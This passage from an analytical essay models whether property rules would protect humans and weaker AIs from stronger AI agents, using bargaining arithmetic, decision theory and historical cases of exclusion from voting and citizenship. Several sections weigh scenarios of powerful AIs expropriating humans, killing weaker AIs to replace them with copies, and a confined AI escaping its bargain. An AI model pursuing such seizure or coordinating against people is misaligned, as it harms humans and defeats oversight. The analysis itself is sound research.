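| Extension: A pulls ahead | 10, 2 | 11, 11 | 1 | 9 |
| Extension: new terms | 10, 2 | 13, 9 | 3 | 7 |

In the extension, A has little to lose from a fight and B has a lot, so B accepts 9 instead of 11. If the gap widens until anarchy would give A 12 and B nothing, A's gain from the contract falls back to 1, and B may have to give up another 2. A capability-blind right can shrink to a floor in this way without anyone breaking a rule, because B consents to every step. If A could get more than 22 units alone, no division of the 22 would satisfy it, and B would lose the floor too.

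Agents that foresee renegotiation still have a reason to sign. Suppose two agents are equally likely to become A or B, and they expect renegotiation to change their shares from 11 units each to 15 and 7 once they know which is which. An agent with square-root utility values an even chance of 15 or 7 units as much as a guaranteed 10.6, compared with 11 if the terms never changed and 5.2 in anarchy. Most of its gain comes from avoiding fights, and renegotiation preserves that gain.

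### De Jasay's objection

Buchanan's contract needs a state to enforce it, and the state is a strong agent that might itself break the rules. The economist Anthony de Jasay thought it was wishful thinking to expect a constitution to stop it. A constitution cannot enforce itself, so somebody has to interpret and apply it. According to Econlib's summary of the dispute, de Jasay argued that a coalition with just over half the votes will get the constitution it wants, by reinterpreting the old one if necessary. Requiring a larger majority doesn't help, because the coalition can bribe enough members of the other side.

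Suppose the ten agents can repeal the blind rule only with nine votes, so the eight strongest need the vote of one of the two weakest. In case 1, if nine agents rob the tenth, they have 7.5 credits to split, and each gains 0.83. The ninth agent therefore does better by voting for repeal in return for a share, unless it expects to be the next victim.

De Jasay also doubted that people could agree on general rules, because agreeing on a rule amounts to agreeing on its probable effects on who gets what. When everyone is uncertain about their rank and has the same odds, a rule's probable effects are the same for everyone, which answers this objection. The objection about enforcement remains, because it arises after ranks are known.

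An Econlib writer thinks American constitutional history since the late 19th century does little to refute de Jasay. One reader, Max Molden, replied that the vast majority of citizens today need not fear arbitrary acts by their rulers. If Molden is right, and if a written text cannot restrain anyone, then what protects citizens must be how people respond when a ruler oversteps.

### Groups that react together

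Weingast's central claim in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) is that limits on a ruler last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that the ruler finds it worthwhile to respect them without an outside enforcer. In his model, a ruler can be held to limits only if separate groups of citizens react together to a violation against any one group.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Two groups own 10 credits each, and a ruler can take 4 from either. Resisting costs a group 1 credit, and the ruler loses power only if both groups resist. A victim that resists alone ends up with 5 credits instead of 6, so it gives in. The other group has lost nothing yet, but if it thinks the ruler will pick a victim at random every period, it expects to lose 2 credits in each later period. It should then help the victim resist as long as it values each period more than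 a third as much as the one before.

But if a ruler always robs the same group, or shares the proceeds with the other group, the other group has no reason to help the victims. Weingast describes policing rights as a coordination problem with asymmetries that citizens find hard to resolve on their own. Citizens also have to agree on what counts as a violation.

Weingast's examples include England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s, Charles II suppressed the Whigs with the support of their rivals, the Tories. His successor, James II, alienated the Tories as well, and in 1688 the two parties joined forces against him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed things a monarch must not do, which made later violations easier to recognise.

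Violations of a capability-blind right are easier to recognize, because any seizure from anyone violates it. Under a floor rule, agents have to check how much the victim has left, and under a threshold rule, they may disagree about which side of the threshold the victim was on. But recognizing a violation helps the weakest only if agents strong enough to do damage respond to it. Strong agents also need allies, who will want some way to hold them to their promises, but an agent that is no use as an ally cannot demand this.

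### Whether weaker AIs would strike

Assadi's suggestion that weaker AIs might refuse to work after humans are expropriated has the same structure as Weingast's model, because one group would react to an attack on another. In the interview with Filan, Assadi called this refusal a general strike.

Suppose humans own 50 credits, and the strongest AIs earn 8 credits per period, after wages, from employing weaker ones. If the strongest AIs value each period's earnings at 0.9 times the previous period's, a permanent strike by the weaker AIs would cost them 80 credits. If seizing the humans' 50 credits would trigger that strike, the strongest AIs would lose more than they gained, so they leave the humans alone.

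Filan described an economy in which the strongest AIs do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent, and humans do none. He objected that the strongest could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the captured machines, whereas the other 49 states could not fill Alaska with copies of their citizens. If the copies brought in 6 of the 8 credits, getting rid of the strikers would cost only 20 credits, so seizing the humans' 50 would be profitable. If the copies did the work better than the strikers, a strike would be no threat.

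Assadi answered that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so weak AIs that expected to lose everything could blow up their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. Filan thought that people or AIs would protect computers better as they became more valuable. Assadi doubted it, since people have put less effort into securing the average computer as computers have become cheaper, but both treated the question as open.

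Assadi also argued that some jobs suit small models. If the economy always needs tiny models for simple, repetitive work, an AI that killed the present ones would have to build more. Filan accepted that such jobs exist. However, the new models would start with no savings and might work for less, so this argument is a stronger reason to preserve jobs for small AIs than to protect the property of the ones that exist now.

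A strike also hurts the strikers. Each weak AI would rather collect its wages while the others hold out, and if most return to work, the rest suffer for nothing. Copies of a single model might find it easier to stick together because they are likely to reason alike. The strongest AIs could try to prevent a strike by promising that no AI would ever lose its property. If weaker AIs believed the promise, they would have no reason to strike on behalf of humans.

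### Arranging enforcement in advance

Agents that expect to be tempted to break the rule once they know their ranks can prepare while they are still uncertain. Forethought suggests that rival powers could grow in step, so that no single betrayal is decisive and each side can punish small ones. For the ten agents, this might mean frequent small upgrades instead of rare large ones. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences so that both nuclear powers stayed vulnerable. This approach requires each side to see what the other is building, and a decisive technology may be easy to hide.

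The parties could also sign short-term agreements and renew them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made countries more willing to sign when they did not know what Antarctica's resources were worth. But a party that has become stronger by the renewal date can demand better terms, as A did in the reversed example.

AI might allow more binding arrangements. Each side could let AI systems enforce the agreement, with the power to damage that side if it cheated. The parties could also build a joint enforcer stronger than any of them. Among humans, everyone would fight to control a world police force, but Forethought hopes that an AI enforcer could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. An enforcer with no interests of its own would largely answer de Jasay's objection, but nobody has tested one, and Forethought is only "more hopeful than not" that high-stakes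 agreements of this kind are possible.

Even a perfect enforcer can enforce only the agreement the parties signed. In the example of the United States and China, a side with a 95 percent chance of winning would sign only if it got at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units.

### Paying after losing the toss

The methods described so far work by making an agent worse off if it breaks the rule. Some decision theorists think an agent might keep a rule even when it would benefit from breaking it, and they illustrate this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging.

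The blogger Scott Alexander tells one version in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay he published on April Fools' Day and presented as speculation. God, whose predictions are always right, tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $5. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin lands heads, and you have to decide whether to pay.

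Paying now gets you nothing. But before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays, because that gives you an even chance of winning $1,000,000 or losing $5. The expected gain is $499,997.50, compared with nothing for someone who refuses.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory pays. Most agents choose whichever act looks best given everything they now know. An updateless agent considers whole policies, which specify what to do in every situation it might face. It rates each policy by its expected utility under the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigned before it learned the facts:

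expected utility of a policy = Σ (prior probability of each possible world × utility of following the policy in that world).

An agent that chooses policies instead of acts carries out the best policy, even in a world where doing so leaves it worse off. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, regard this approach as a promising advance. Philosophers have been slower to accept such theories. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher who refereed a paper on a closely related theory explains why he thinks that theory is wrong.

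### Whether an updateless agent would honour the rule

Before the upgrades, every agent in case 1 preferred the blind rule. An updateless agent that turns out to be strong might leave the weak alone, because that was the better policy before it knew its rank.

But the agent's restraint has to affect how others would have treated it, just as God in the puzzle pays only people who would have paid him. Let r be how much being the kind of agent that spares the weak raises the probability that the strong spare it in the worlds where it is weak. In case 1, a risk-neutral agent that shows restraint gives up 0.8 × 1.875 = 1.5 credits in expectation and gains 0.2 × 10 × r = 2r, so it should honour the rule only if r is above 0.75. The table gives this threshold for each kind of agent.

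| | Risk-neutral agent | Square-root agent |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Case 2 | No value is high enough | 0.69 |

The risk-neutral agent in case 2 would have chosen the threshold rule before the upgrades, and being updateless only makes it keep that choice. Updatelessness can help agents keep a rule that protects the weakest, but it doesn't give them a new reason to choose one.

Alexander thinks the puzzle comes close to Rawls's veil of ignorance. A poor person could tell a rich one that, before God decided which of them would be rich, he had resolved to give if he became the rich one, provided that the other would do the same. A rich person who would pay in the puzzle might agree to give. Alexander admits that this skips some difficulties, such as whether the poor person can really predict what the rich one would do.

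Alexander then imagines superintelligent AIs that merge their goals instead of fighting. They could weight each AI's goals by its strength, so that an AI with a 60 percent chance of winning a war would get 60 percent of the weight. But he suggests they might give weaker AIs more than this proportional share, because any of the AIs could have been the weak one.

In Alexander's short story *[REPOST] The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a newly built AI concludes that an older and much stronger one almost certainly exists, and simulates it to negotiate a surrender. The simulated AI is frightened too, because when it first woke up it could not know that it was the oldest. They agree that the stronger will spare the weaker and any civilisation that might one day build another AI.

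The AIs in the story agree before any of them is sure of its rank, so their situation is closer to Buchanan's veil of uncertainty than to counterfactual mugging. One reader pointed out that the agreement requires diminishing returns, so it might not suit an AI that values every paperclip equally. Another objected that an AI that already exists gains nothing by protecting civilisations that might build its future competitors.

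It is also unclear how AIs would come to be updateless. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of comments on Alexander's essay, points out that an agent's starting point can determine what it becomes. An agent that cares only about what its acts cause might rewrite itself to keep future bargains, because others could then rely on it. But it would have no reason to honour a bargain it would have wanted to make only before it existed. This hardly matters for the ten agents, since they can commit themselves before the upgrades, but it does matter for an AI that is already far stronger than people when it first considers the question.

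Competition may not favour updateless agents either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that a strategy can be best in advance without being best once the facts are known, and that agents with updateless decision theories need not acquire more resources. A strong agent that spares the weak gains fewer resources and grows more slowly than one that robs them, because restraint would benefit it only in worlds where it is weak.

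### Why Soares thinks this won't protect people

Nate Soares agrees that advanced AIs may use a decision theory of this kind, but he denies that it would lead them to treat people well. In his view, such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. An agent that wants paperclips will share with people only if its willingness to share affected what they did.

Suppose people have confined an AI and want to release it only if it will later give them half the universe. They study it without fully understanding it and estimate a 50% chance that it will. Releasing it would then give them a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than they could expect from the next AI, so they release it. But they would also have released an AI that looked the same and intended to keep everything. Their decision did not depend on whether this AI would share, so r is zero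 and the AI keeps everything.

For the bargain to work, people would have to understand the AI well enough to tell whether it would keep its side long after it had become far more intelligent. Soares thinks people who understood an AI that well could more easily build one that treats them well without a bargain. AIs that can inspect one another's minds might be able to make this judgment about each other, in which case r could be high between AIs and close to zero between AIs and people.

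Soares also considers whether an AI might at least leave people a single star system, which is such a small part of what it could reach that even a tiny r might justify giving it up. He replies that an AI would need only about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence to rule out a dependence that small, and that a superintelligence could probably get it by studying how people made their decision. This is the least certain part of his case, because an AI that gains very little from its last star might give it up for a much smaller chance of a return than one that values every star equally.

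### Which prior the agent uses

An updateless agent has to decide which of the facts it knows to set aside. Suppose r is 1, the value most favourable to restraint. A risk-neutral agent in case 1 will keep to the blind rule if its prior chance of landing in the bottom two was above 0.158, the same break-even probability as before. If it reasons from the moment before the upgrades, that chance was 0.2 and it spares the weak. If it reasons from a later moment, when early test results had already cut the chance to 0.05, it robs them. The agent held each of these priors at some point, and the theory doesn't specify which one to use.

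An AI deciding how to treat people would have to reason from before its own origin was settled, because a prior that includes that origin gives it no chance of having been human. Stuart Armstrong examines an agreement among all possible agents that ignores which of them exist. Such an agreement might include people, but it would also include every other possible agent. Issawiki discusses whether the agreement should count every individual, which would reward those that multiply fastest, or one AI per universe. The site also discusses what to do about an AI whose goals were so awkward that it could never have been strong in any world.

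Going back that far can also make an agent set aside its own goals. *Geometric UDT* describes an agent that does not yet know whether it values puppies or rainbows. In the simple version, puppies are worth 90 in the world where it values them, and rainbows are worth 100 in the world where it values them. Its best policy is to find out which it values and make that, which has an expected value of 95. But if each goal also counts what happens in the other world, always making rainbows has an expected value of 100, so an updateless agent would make rainbows even after learning that it values puppies. The ten agents avoid this problem because they know their goals and are uncertain only about their rank.

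An agent that chooses a prior also chooses how much to learn before committing. If it waits to see what its rivals do, it can adapt, but its rivals can exploit this by committing to an aggressive policy first and leaving it to back down. Each agent may therefore want to commit early, when it knows least. Two agents could each commit to taking half of the other's credits whatever the other did. After the upgrades, they would fight even if both could see that fighting would leave them worse off.

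## Voting and citizenship rules written by groups that knew their position

People have written many lasting rules about who may vote or be a citizen, though AI agents have yet to write one about who may own things. The people who wrote these rules usually knew whether they would qualify. If groups that expect to stay dominant behave as Buchanan and Tullock feared, we would expect these people to have adopted threshold rules, and self-interest to have affected where they set the threshold.

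The ten agents in case 1, where taking wastes a quarter of the credits, show how. Suppose one developer built six of them and another built four, and a rule needs six votes to pass. A test of ability would fail two of the six and three of the four. The six could propose any of these rules:

| Rule | Who loses everything | Income of each protected agent | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test | Two of the six, three of the four | 17.5 | 5 |
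| Ability test, with the six exempt | Three of the four | 13.2 | 7 |
| Only the six may own credits | All of the four | 15 | 6 |

The most capable of the six group members would earn the most under a test with no exemptions, but that rule falls one vote short because the two members who would fail the test vote against it. Those two support the test if the whole group is exempt from it. Members earn more under a rule that protects only the group than under the exemption, because they can also rob the one outsider who would have passed the test.

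We should therefore expect self-interested rule-writers to protect only their own group. If a higher law forbids them to name that group, we should expect them to use a test of ability that fails as many outsiders as possible, and to exempt their own weaker members only as far as they need those members' support.

### Slavery in the Constitution of 1787

Of the 55 delegates who wrote the US Constitution, 25 owned slaves, by Liberty Fund's count, and none was a slave. James Madison concluded that the real conflict of interests was between northern and southern states, and that slavery divided them.

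Some delegates did appeal to uncertainty. George Mason warned that their descendants might fall into the lowest classes. Gouverneur Morris, in a speech Vermeule quotes, urged the delegates not to cling to the interests of their home states, since nobody could say whether he or his children would still live there the next year. Both arguments apply only to positions that a delegate's family might one day occupy. A rich man's grandchildren could become poor or move to Georgia, but they could not become slaves if their mothers were free, because slavery passed from mother to child.

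The delegates protected slavery in several clauses of the Constitution. According to Dougherty's *Slavery in the Constitution*, the Lower South states helped win a guarantee that fugitive slaves would be returned, a ban on export tariffs, and a bar on federal interference with the slave trade until 1808. Another article prohibited amending the slave-trade clause before that date. None of these clauses contains the word "slavery". Prologue Magazine notes that the Constitution refers to "other persons" or "such persons", and that William Paterson of New Jersey told the Convention that the previous Congress had been ashamed to write "slaves".

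The US Constitution's best-known clause on slavery counted three fifths of each state's slaves when allotting seats in the House of Representatives. According to AAIHS's *A Compact for the Good of America?*, an essay from a society of historians, the southern states had 49 percent of the population with slaves included and 39 percent without them. Counting three fifths of the slaves gave these states about 45 percent. Gouverneur Morris objected to counting slaves at all: "Are they men? Then make them citizens, and let them vote." If they were property, he asked, why did no other kind of property count? Enslaved people could not vote, but under the clause each additional one gave a state's free voters more weight in Congress.

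The delegates were less certain about the future balance of power between North and South, and this uncertainty did lead to protections for a minority. Southern delegates could not be sure of winning later votes in Congress, so they bargained for guarantees. Those guarantees benefited slaveholders, who took part in the bargaining.

Elsewhere in the document, the delegates protected people more evenly. They barred legislatures from punishing acts that were legal when committed and from convicting named people without trial. Vermeule interprets these bans as ways of keeping legislators from knowing whom a law will hurt. A delegate could easily imagine his enemies controlling a future legislature, so he had reason to want such protection for himself, but he had no similar reason to want protection against slavery.

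Self-interest does not explain every vote. Mallon (2016), in *The South and Voting on the Three-Fifths Compromise*, points out that Maryland, Virginia and North Carolina voted against counting Black people equally with whites, although a full count would have given them more seats. They upheld the compromise instead, perhaps because they feared losing the whole deal. Delegates also generally agreed that slavery contradicted the country's goals, according to Teaching American History's *Debates in the Constitutional Convention*, and even some southerners spoke of its evils. Northern delegates who shared that view may have accepted the clauses to keep South Carolina and Georgia in the union.

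### Whether delegates voted for their own interests

In 1913 the historian Charles Beard argued that the framers of the Constitution had designed it to serve their own economic interests. Most historians had rejected this by the 1960s. *Economic Interests and the American Constitution* (McGuire and Ohsfeldt, 1984) gave Beard's idea its first rigorous statistical test, and *An Economic Model of Voting Behaviour over Specific Issues* (McGuire and Ohsfeldt, 1986) extended that test with new data on the people the delegates represented.

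Studies of this kind estimate how each characteristic of a delegate changes his chance of voting yes while holding the others constant. One common form is the logistic model, in which

probability of a yes vote = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a weighted sum of characteristics such as slave ownership, holdings of public debt and the wealth of the delegate's district. McGuire and Ohsfeldt found that delegates who owned slaves, or represented people who did, were more likely to oppose measures favouring a national form of government. In later work by McGuire that Vermeule cites, votes followed the economic interests of constituents more closely than those of the delegates themselves.

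McGuire extended the analysis in a book, *To Form a More Perfect Union*. The economist Russell Sobel, reviewing it for the Independent Institute, reports that slave ownership, debt holdings and local commerce all correlated significantly with how the framers voted. But McGuire repeatedly describes these interests as relevant "at the margin", alongside political philosophy and many other factors. In the logistic model, such an interest could decide close votes without changing many delegates' minds. For example, if owning slaves lowered z by 1 (an invented figure), an otherwise undecided delegate's chance of voting yes would drop from 50 percent to 27 percent, while a delegate who was otherwise 95 percent likely to vote yes would drop only to 87 percent.

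The data are also weaker than the method, because the Convention recorded only how each state voted. Heckelman explains in *Delegate Votes on 28 Motions at the United States Constitutional Convention, 1787* that researchers infer individual votes from speeches, manuscripts and the rule that a majority of each delegation decided its vote. For example, if a delegation of five voted yes and two members had spoken against the motion, the other three must have voted for it. Most cases are less clear, and a delegate may not have voted the way he spoke.

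Heckelman and Dougherty (2007), in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitutional Convention of 1787 Revisited*, observed that the statistical studies had all relied on the same 16 roll calls. They dropped delegates who had been absent, inferred the votes again from primary sources and tried different subsets of the motions, and still found that personal interests mattered. Pope and Treier, in *Voting for a founding*, also criticised the reliance on a handful of votes, and modelled the Convention's first two months using individual and state votes together. Blackman (2011), in *Analyzing the Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention*, quotes a draft study that found delegates divided mainly over how strong a national government they wanted. Slave ownership and bank securities helped predict a delegate's position, but so did the kind of political office he had held.

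The evidence shows that many delegates could see what particular clauses would do for them and voted accordingly. But one of McGuire's main findings is that personal interests influenced the specific content of the Constitution more than its overall design. This partly supports Buchanan's side, because Brennan and Buchanan expected people to be less sure of their own stake in more general rules. Sobel therefore goes too far in concluding that no real constitution can satisfy the conditions of a veil of ignorance.

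The same distinction limits Caplan's claim that most constitutional rules preserve existing advantages. In Econlib's *Magna Carta Club*, he concedes that some may have been chosen behind a veil. The three-fifths clause fits his claim well. The slave-trade clause fits it less well because the slaveholders secured it for only 20 years, and the bans on retroactive punishment preserved nobody's advantage.

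These statistics cannot explain why enslaved people had no rights under the document. No delegate was enslaved, so researchers cannot use the votes to estimate how being enslaved would have affected a delegate's vote.

### Louisiana's test and the people it spared

The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Between 1890 and 1908, southern states run by white Democrats evaded it by requiring voters to pass literacy tests, own property or pay a poll tax, a fee for voting.

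Louisiana kept counts by race. The figures through January 1898 come from *The Louisiana Story*. The 1900 figures combine percentages from that source with a count from the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day May 12, 1898*.

| Date | Black registered voters | White registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 |
| 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| 1 January 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| 1900 | about 5,000 | about 120,000 |

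By 1904 only about 1,000 Black voters remained.

Most of this collapse had happened by January 1898, although many accounts attribute it to the constitution that Louisiana adopted that May. 64 Parishes attributes the earlier fall to new registration laws, which removed 90 percent of Black voters and 55 percent of white voters from the rolls. Some of these voters may not have registered again yet, but a party that depended on white votes could hardly ignore losing 90,000 white voters.

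According to the text in BlackPast's *(1898) Louisiana Grandfather Clause* (2010), the new constitution required a voter to show that he could read and write by filling in an application without help, in English or his mother tongue. A man who could not write could qualify by owning property worth $300. The "grandfather clause", as Medina describes it in *The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder*, exempted from both requirements men who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1867, along with their male descendants who were already over 21. Black men in the South could not yet vote on that date, so the exemption covered almost only white men, and the apparent test of ability in practice separated voters by race.

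North Carolina's drafters had the same problem and also used a grandfather clause to solve it. According to NCpedia's *Grandfather Clause*, they knew that their literacy test could exclude illiterate whites and considered this politically unacceptable. They also needed white votes to pass the amendment, because it went to a popular vote in 1900.

The groups that wrote these rules stated their aims openly. North Carolina's Democrats admitted during the campaign that their main goal was to eliminate Black voters as a political factor. In Louisiana, Thomas Semmes, who led the convention's judiciary committee, praised a provision on juries for helping "to establish the supremacy of the white race in this State".

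Louisiana's white landowners were certain of their race but much less certain of keeping power. Black voters had slightly outnumbered white ones as recently as 1888, and in 1896 an alliance of Populists and Republicans had seriously threatened the Democrats. 64 Parishes says Governor Murphy Foster and other white landowners feared that free elections would let Black people take revenge on their former enslavers, although Black lawmakers had shown no such tendency during Reconstruction. Buchanan and Tullock expected people who might lose power to want rules that protect the losers, but Louisiana's landowners could instead remove the voters who might take power from them.

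### The white voters who stayed off the rolls

The exemption did not protect every poor white voter. About 44,000 fewer white men were on Louisiana's rolls in 1900 than in 1897, a drop of roughly a quarter. The old rolls may have included men who had died or moved away, but other southern states lost white voters too. History Matters estimates that the voting restrictions of this period cut turnout by more than a third overall and by almost two thirds among Black voters. Black voters could account for the whole decline only if they had cast about half of all votes beforehand. In most southern states they had not, so many white people must also have stopped voting.

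The limits of the grandfather clause count against the simple account in which white drafters protected all white people. The clause waived the literacy and property requirements but not the poll tax, so a poor man could register and still be unable to afford to vote. It also expired, so a white boy who was 15 in 1898 would have to meet the ordinary requirements when he turned 21, even if his father was exempt. This suggests that the drafters were not trying to protect every future white voter and may have wanted the support of men who were already voting.

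Historians disagree about whether the drafters meant to exclude poor whites. Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century* treats their exclusion as a mistake that officials quickly corrected. *James Lee Dickey*, a study of a Black leader in Texas, describes southern governments as seeking "rule by intelligent property holders", with barriers against poor whites as well as Black people. White registration recovered after January 1898, which fits the first view, but the poll tax fits the second. Both could be true if the landowners wanted poor whites as allies against Black voters but also wanted to limit how many of them voted.

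Louisiana may also have been following a wider trend. Between 1889 and 1913, according to History Matters, nine states outside the South began requiring voters to read English, and reformers there often targeted immigrants. This helps explain why a literacy test seemed respectable, but not why Louisiana exempted men whose grandfathers had voted.

Capable outsiders can pass a test with a fixed standard, which is another drawback for the group that wrote it. In 1921, after the Supreme Court had struck down grandfather clauses, Louisiana adopted an "understanding clause" that let registrars ask applicants to interpret a passage of the constitution and decide whether the answers were good enough. Cubbison and White, in *Suppressing Black Votes* (2021), compared parishes that used the clause with those that did not. Black registration dropped by nearly 30 percentage points where registrars used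 it, with little effect on white registration. In the ten-agent example, such a clause would let the six exclude the outsider who could have passed the test.

### How exclusion creates a gap in ability

Black Louisianians were less likely than white ones to be able to read in 1898, but they were not less capable by nature. Before the Civil War, Louisiana had made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and a Black man who was 50 in 1898 had probably spent his whole childhood in slavery. The literacy test measured a skill that earlier laws had kept him from learning. Losing the vote then made it harder for Black parents to demand better schools, so exclusion could reproduce the literacy gap that its defenders used to justify it.

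An ownership rule could do the same to AI agents. Suppose the ten agents can buy an upgrade every period for 5 credits. Under the blind rule, everyone can pay, so any agent may still fall to the bottom in the next reshuffle. Under the threshold rule, the bottom two have nothing to spend, so they miss the upgrade and stay at the bottom.

After one round of taking, the other eight agents no longer risk falling that far. In case 1, all ten would have voted for the blind rule before the first reshuffle, but eight would now vote against restoring it. Anyone who later looked at the records would find the same two agents failing every test, so rank would seem to have always been predictable, when the rule had made it predictable.

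### Athens and citizenship by descent

Athens based citizenship on parentage rather than ability. In 451/450 BC its assembly adopted a proposal by Pericles, the city's leading politician, to limit citizenship to people with two Athenian parents. One had previously been enough. In *Perikles' Citizenship Law*, Blok (2009) calls this the first known definition of citizenship by a Greek city. A foreigner who was rich, skilled and useful to Athens could still be excluded, while an Athenian who lost his money or his health remained a citizen.

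The men who voted for the law could predict almost exactly how it would affect them. It was not retroactive, so their own citizenship was safe, and they could protect their future children by marrying Athenians. The historian Sally Humphreys has suggested that the law did apply to children who were still minors. If so, some fathers with foreign wives had something to lose, but most voters did not.

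Their reasons for wanting the law are much less clear. Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* (which may be a pupil's work) attributes it to a great increase in the number of citizens. Blok doubts this, because wars had killed at least 16,000 men in the previous 15 years, perhaps a third of the adult male population. She thinks the explanation reflects Aristotle's theory that well-ordered cities restrict citizenship.

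Dēmos, an online history of Athenian democracy, offers a more directly self-interested motive: the citizens of a great empire did not want to share its privileges. Blok objects that Athens probably did not yet pay its jurors in 451, and that the number of jurors was the same whether the city had 30,000 male citizens or 50,000. The second objection is weaker, because a fixed number of places would give each citizen a reason to want fewer rivals. If 6,000 citizens serve as jurors, a man's chance of a place is one in five among 30,000 and about one in eight among 50,000.

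In 445 the king of Egypt sent the Athenians 40,000 measures of grain, which nobody voting on the citizenship law in 451 could have known was coming. Plutarch says in *Life of Pericles, 37* that the courts then convicted nearly 5,000 people of posing as citizens and sold them into slavery, leaving 14,040 citizens. On those numbers, the convictions raised each citizen's share from 2.1 measures to 2.8. Historians disagree about how far to trust the story. Valdés Guía, in *Excluded form citizenship with Pericle's Law (Plut. Per. 37.3-4)*, explores the possibility that many of the victims were lower-class foreigners who had enrolled by fraud.

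Other explanations concern marriage. According to PBS's *Pericles' Rise to power*, the law's main effect was to weaken aristocrats, who had formed alliances by marrying into leading families abroad. But the law did not forbid such marriages, and Blok accepts an argument that most new citizens with one foreign parent came from ordinary families, many of them in settlements overseas. Some historians see the law as an attempt at ethnic purity, inspired by the myth that Athenians had sprung from their own soil. Blok replies that the strongest versions of the myth appeared at least 30 years after the law, so they were more likely a result of the law than a cause.

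Her own explanation starts from religion. Certain families inherited the city's major priesthoods, and she argues that they already required two Athenian parents. In her account, Pericles gave ordinary citizens the same standing as those families by requiring two Athenian parents of everyone. Athens later chose a priestess of Athena Nike by lot from all Athenian women. Scholars date that decision to either the early 440s or the mid-420s, and the later date would weaken the connection with Pericles' law.

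If Blok is right, the voters mainly wanted to make Athenians equal regardless of wealth, rather than to keep foreigners out, but they did it by closing the group. A single vote can give all members a right regardless of capability and completely exclude everyone else. A rule that only AIs may own property would do both. The Athenian law may also have created a new class of outsiders. *The Origin of Metic Status at Athens* (2010) argues that Athens first defined the legal status of resident foreigners at about the time of the law, although others date this decades earlier.

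Pericles misjudged his own position. He had legitimate sons when he proposed the law, but they died in the plague of 430/429, and his surviving son was by Aspasia of Miletus, a foreigner. Plutarch writes that Pericles asked the Athenians to suspend the law, and that they took pity on him and let him enrol the boy. Carawan (2008), in *Pericles the Younger and the Citizenship Law*, argues that they instead amended it for every father who had lost his legitimate heirs. Either way, they admitted a citizen's son and still excluded other foreigners' children. When the Athenians reimposed the full rule in 403/402, after relaxing it during the Peloponnesian War, they again exempted everyone already enrolled.

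## Why excluded groups gained rights

The drafters of Louisiana's constitution and the Athenian citizenship law knew they would qualify, and they shut others out. Yet many excluded groups later gained rights with the agreement of people who could have refused. During the 19th century, all-male legislatures in Britain and the United States let married women own property, and most Western countries gave working men the vote. If the powerful agreed because they had become less sure of their own future, these cases would support the constitutional argument.

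If that explanation is right, rights should widen when the powerful become more likely to lose their position, and first in places where people often change rank. The new rights should go to people in positions that the powerful might one day occupy. For example, a landowner whose sons could lose the land has a reason to drop a property test for voting, but because he will never be a wife, he has no such reason to let wives own property.

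### Why men gave property rights to married women

Under English common law, which also shaped American law, a single woman could own property and make contracts. When she married, her husband took over those rights and her earnings. In *Women's Liberation*, Doepke and Tertilt (2009) ask why men changed this decades before women could vote.

They argue that each man wanted to keep power over his own wife but stood to gain if other men's wives had rights. The law had to treat all wives alike, so he had to weigh the loss against the gain.

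In their model, a man's utility has four parts:

log(his consumption) + σ · log(his wife's consumption) + a value for the number of his children + γ · (the average utility of his sons and daughters).

The husband gives his wife's consumption a weight σ that is less than 1, so he values it less than his own. If he makes all the decisions, he gives her σ times what he takes himself. If the law gives them equal power, they consume equal amounts.

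In the model, a father knows he will never be a wife, but half of his children are daughters, so he dislikes a law that gives his sons-in-law all the power. An AI that expects to become obsolete is in a similar position, because it too expects part of what it cares about to end up on the weaker side.

Concern for daughters is probably not enough, though. In Doepke and Tertilt's numerical example, σ is 0.66, so a husband with full power takes about 60 percent of the couple's consumption. If parents do not educate their children and a single vote settles the law forever, the man in this example would lose 0.035 units of utility by giving up his power and gain only 0.025 from equality for all his descendants, so he votes to keep his power. If each generation can vote again, he has even less reason to give it up, because he can leave reform to his sons.

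Education can give men a reason to support women's rights. Doepke and Tertilt assume that mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare, and they cite studies in which women who controlled household spending spent more on children. In their model, equal power between spouses therefore leads families to have fewer children and educate them more. A man gains when other families educate their children more, because those children will marry his. He also wants his daughters' children to get more schooling than his sons-in-law would choose.

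These gains grow with the return to education, which is how much a child's earnings rise with time spent learning. Doepke and Tertilt prove that above some level of this return, men vote for equal power if fathers put more than a third as much weight on their children's welfare as mothers do. In their numerical example, parents start educating children in the fourth generation and men vote for equal power in the sixth.

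The result depends on marriage between families. Without it, a high return to education makes men prefer to keep their power, even though they still have daughters. So in the model, love for their daughters is not enough to make men pass these laws. They must also need something from other families that they cannot get by contract.

### Evidence from the property laws

Maine let married women own separate property in 1844 and New York followed in 1848. England passed its Married Women's Property Act in 1870 and extended it in 1874 and 1882. Doepke and Tertilt show that schooling rose and family size fell during the same period.

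| | Earlier in the century | Around 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, United States | almost 7 (1800) | about 3.5 |
| Primary school enrolment, United States | under 50% (1840) | about 100% |
| School attendance at ages 5 to 14, England | under 10% (1850) | about 70% |

Public debate also increasingly linked women's rights to education. Among articles in the London *Times* that mentioned women's rights, the share that also mentioned education rose from 23 percent in 1840–1869 to 41 percent in 1870–1899. A New York merchant told a parliamentary committee in 1868 that his state had changed its law partly so that mothers could provide for children whose fathers neglected them. He added that almost all women there now sent their children to school.

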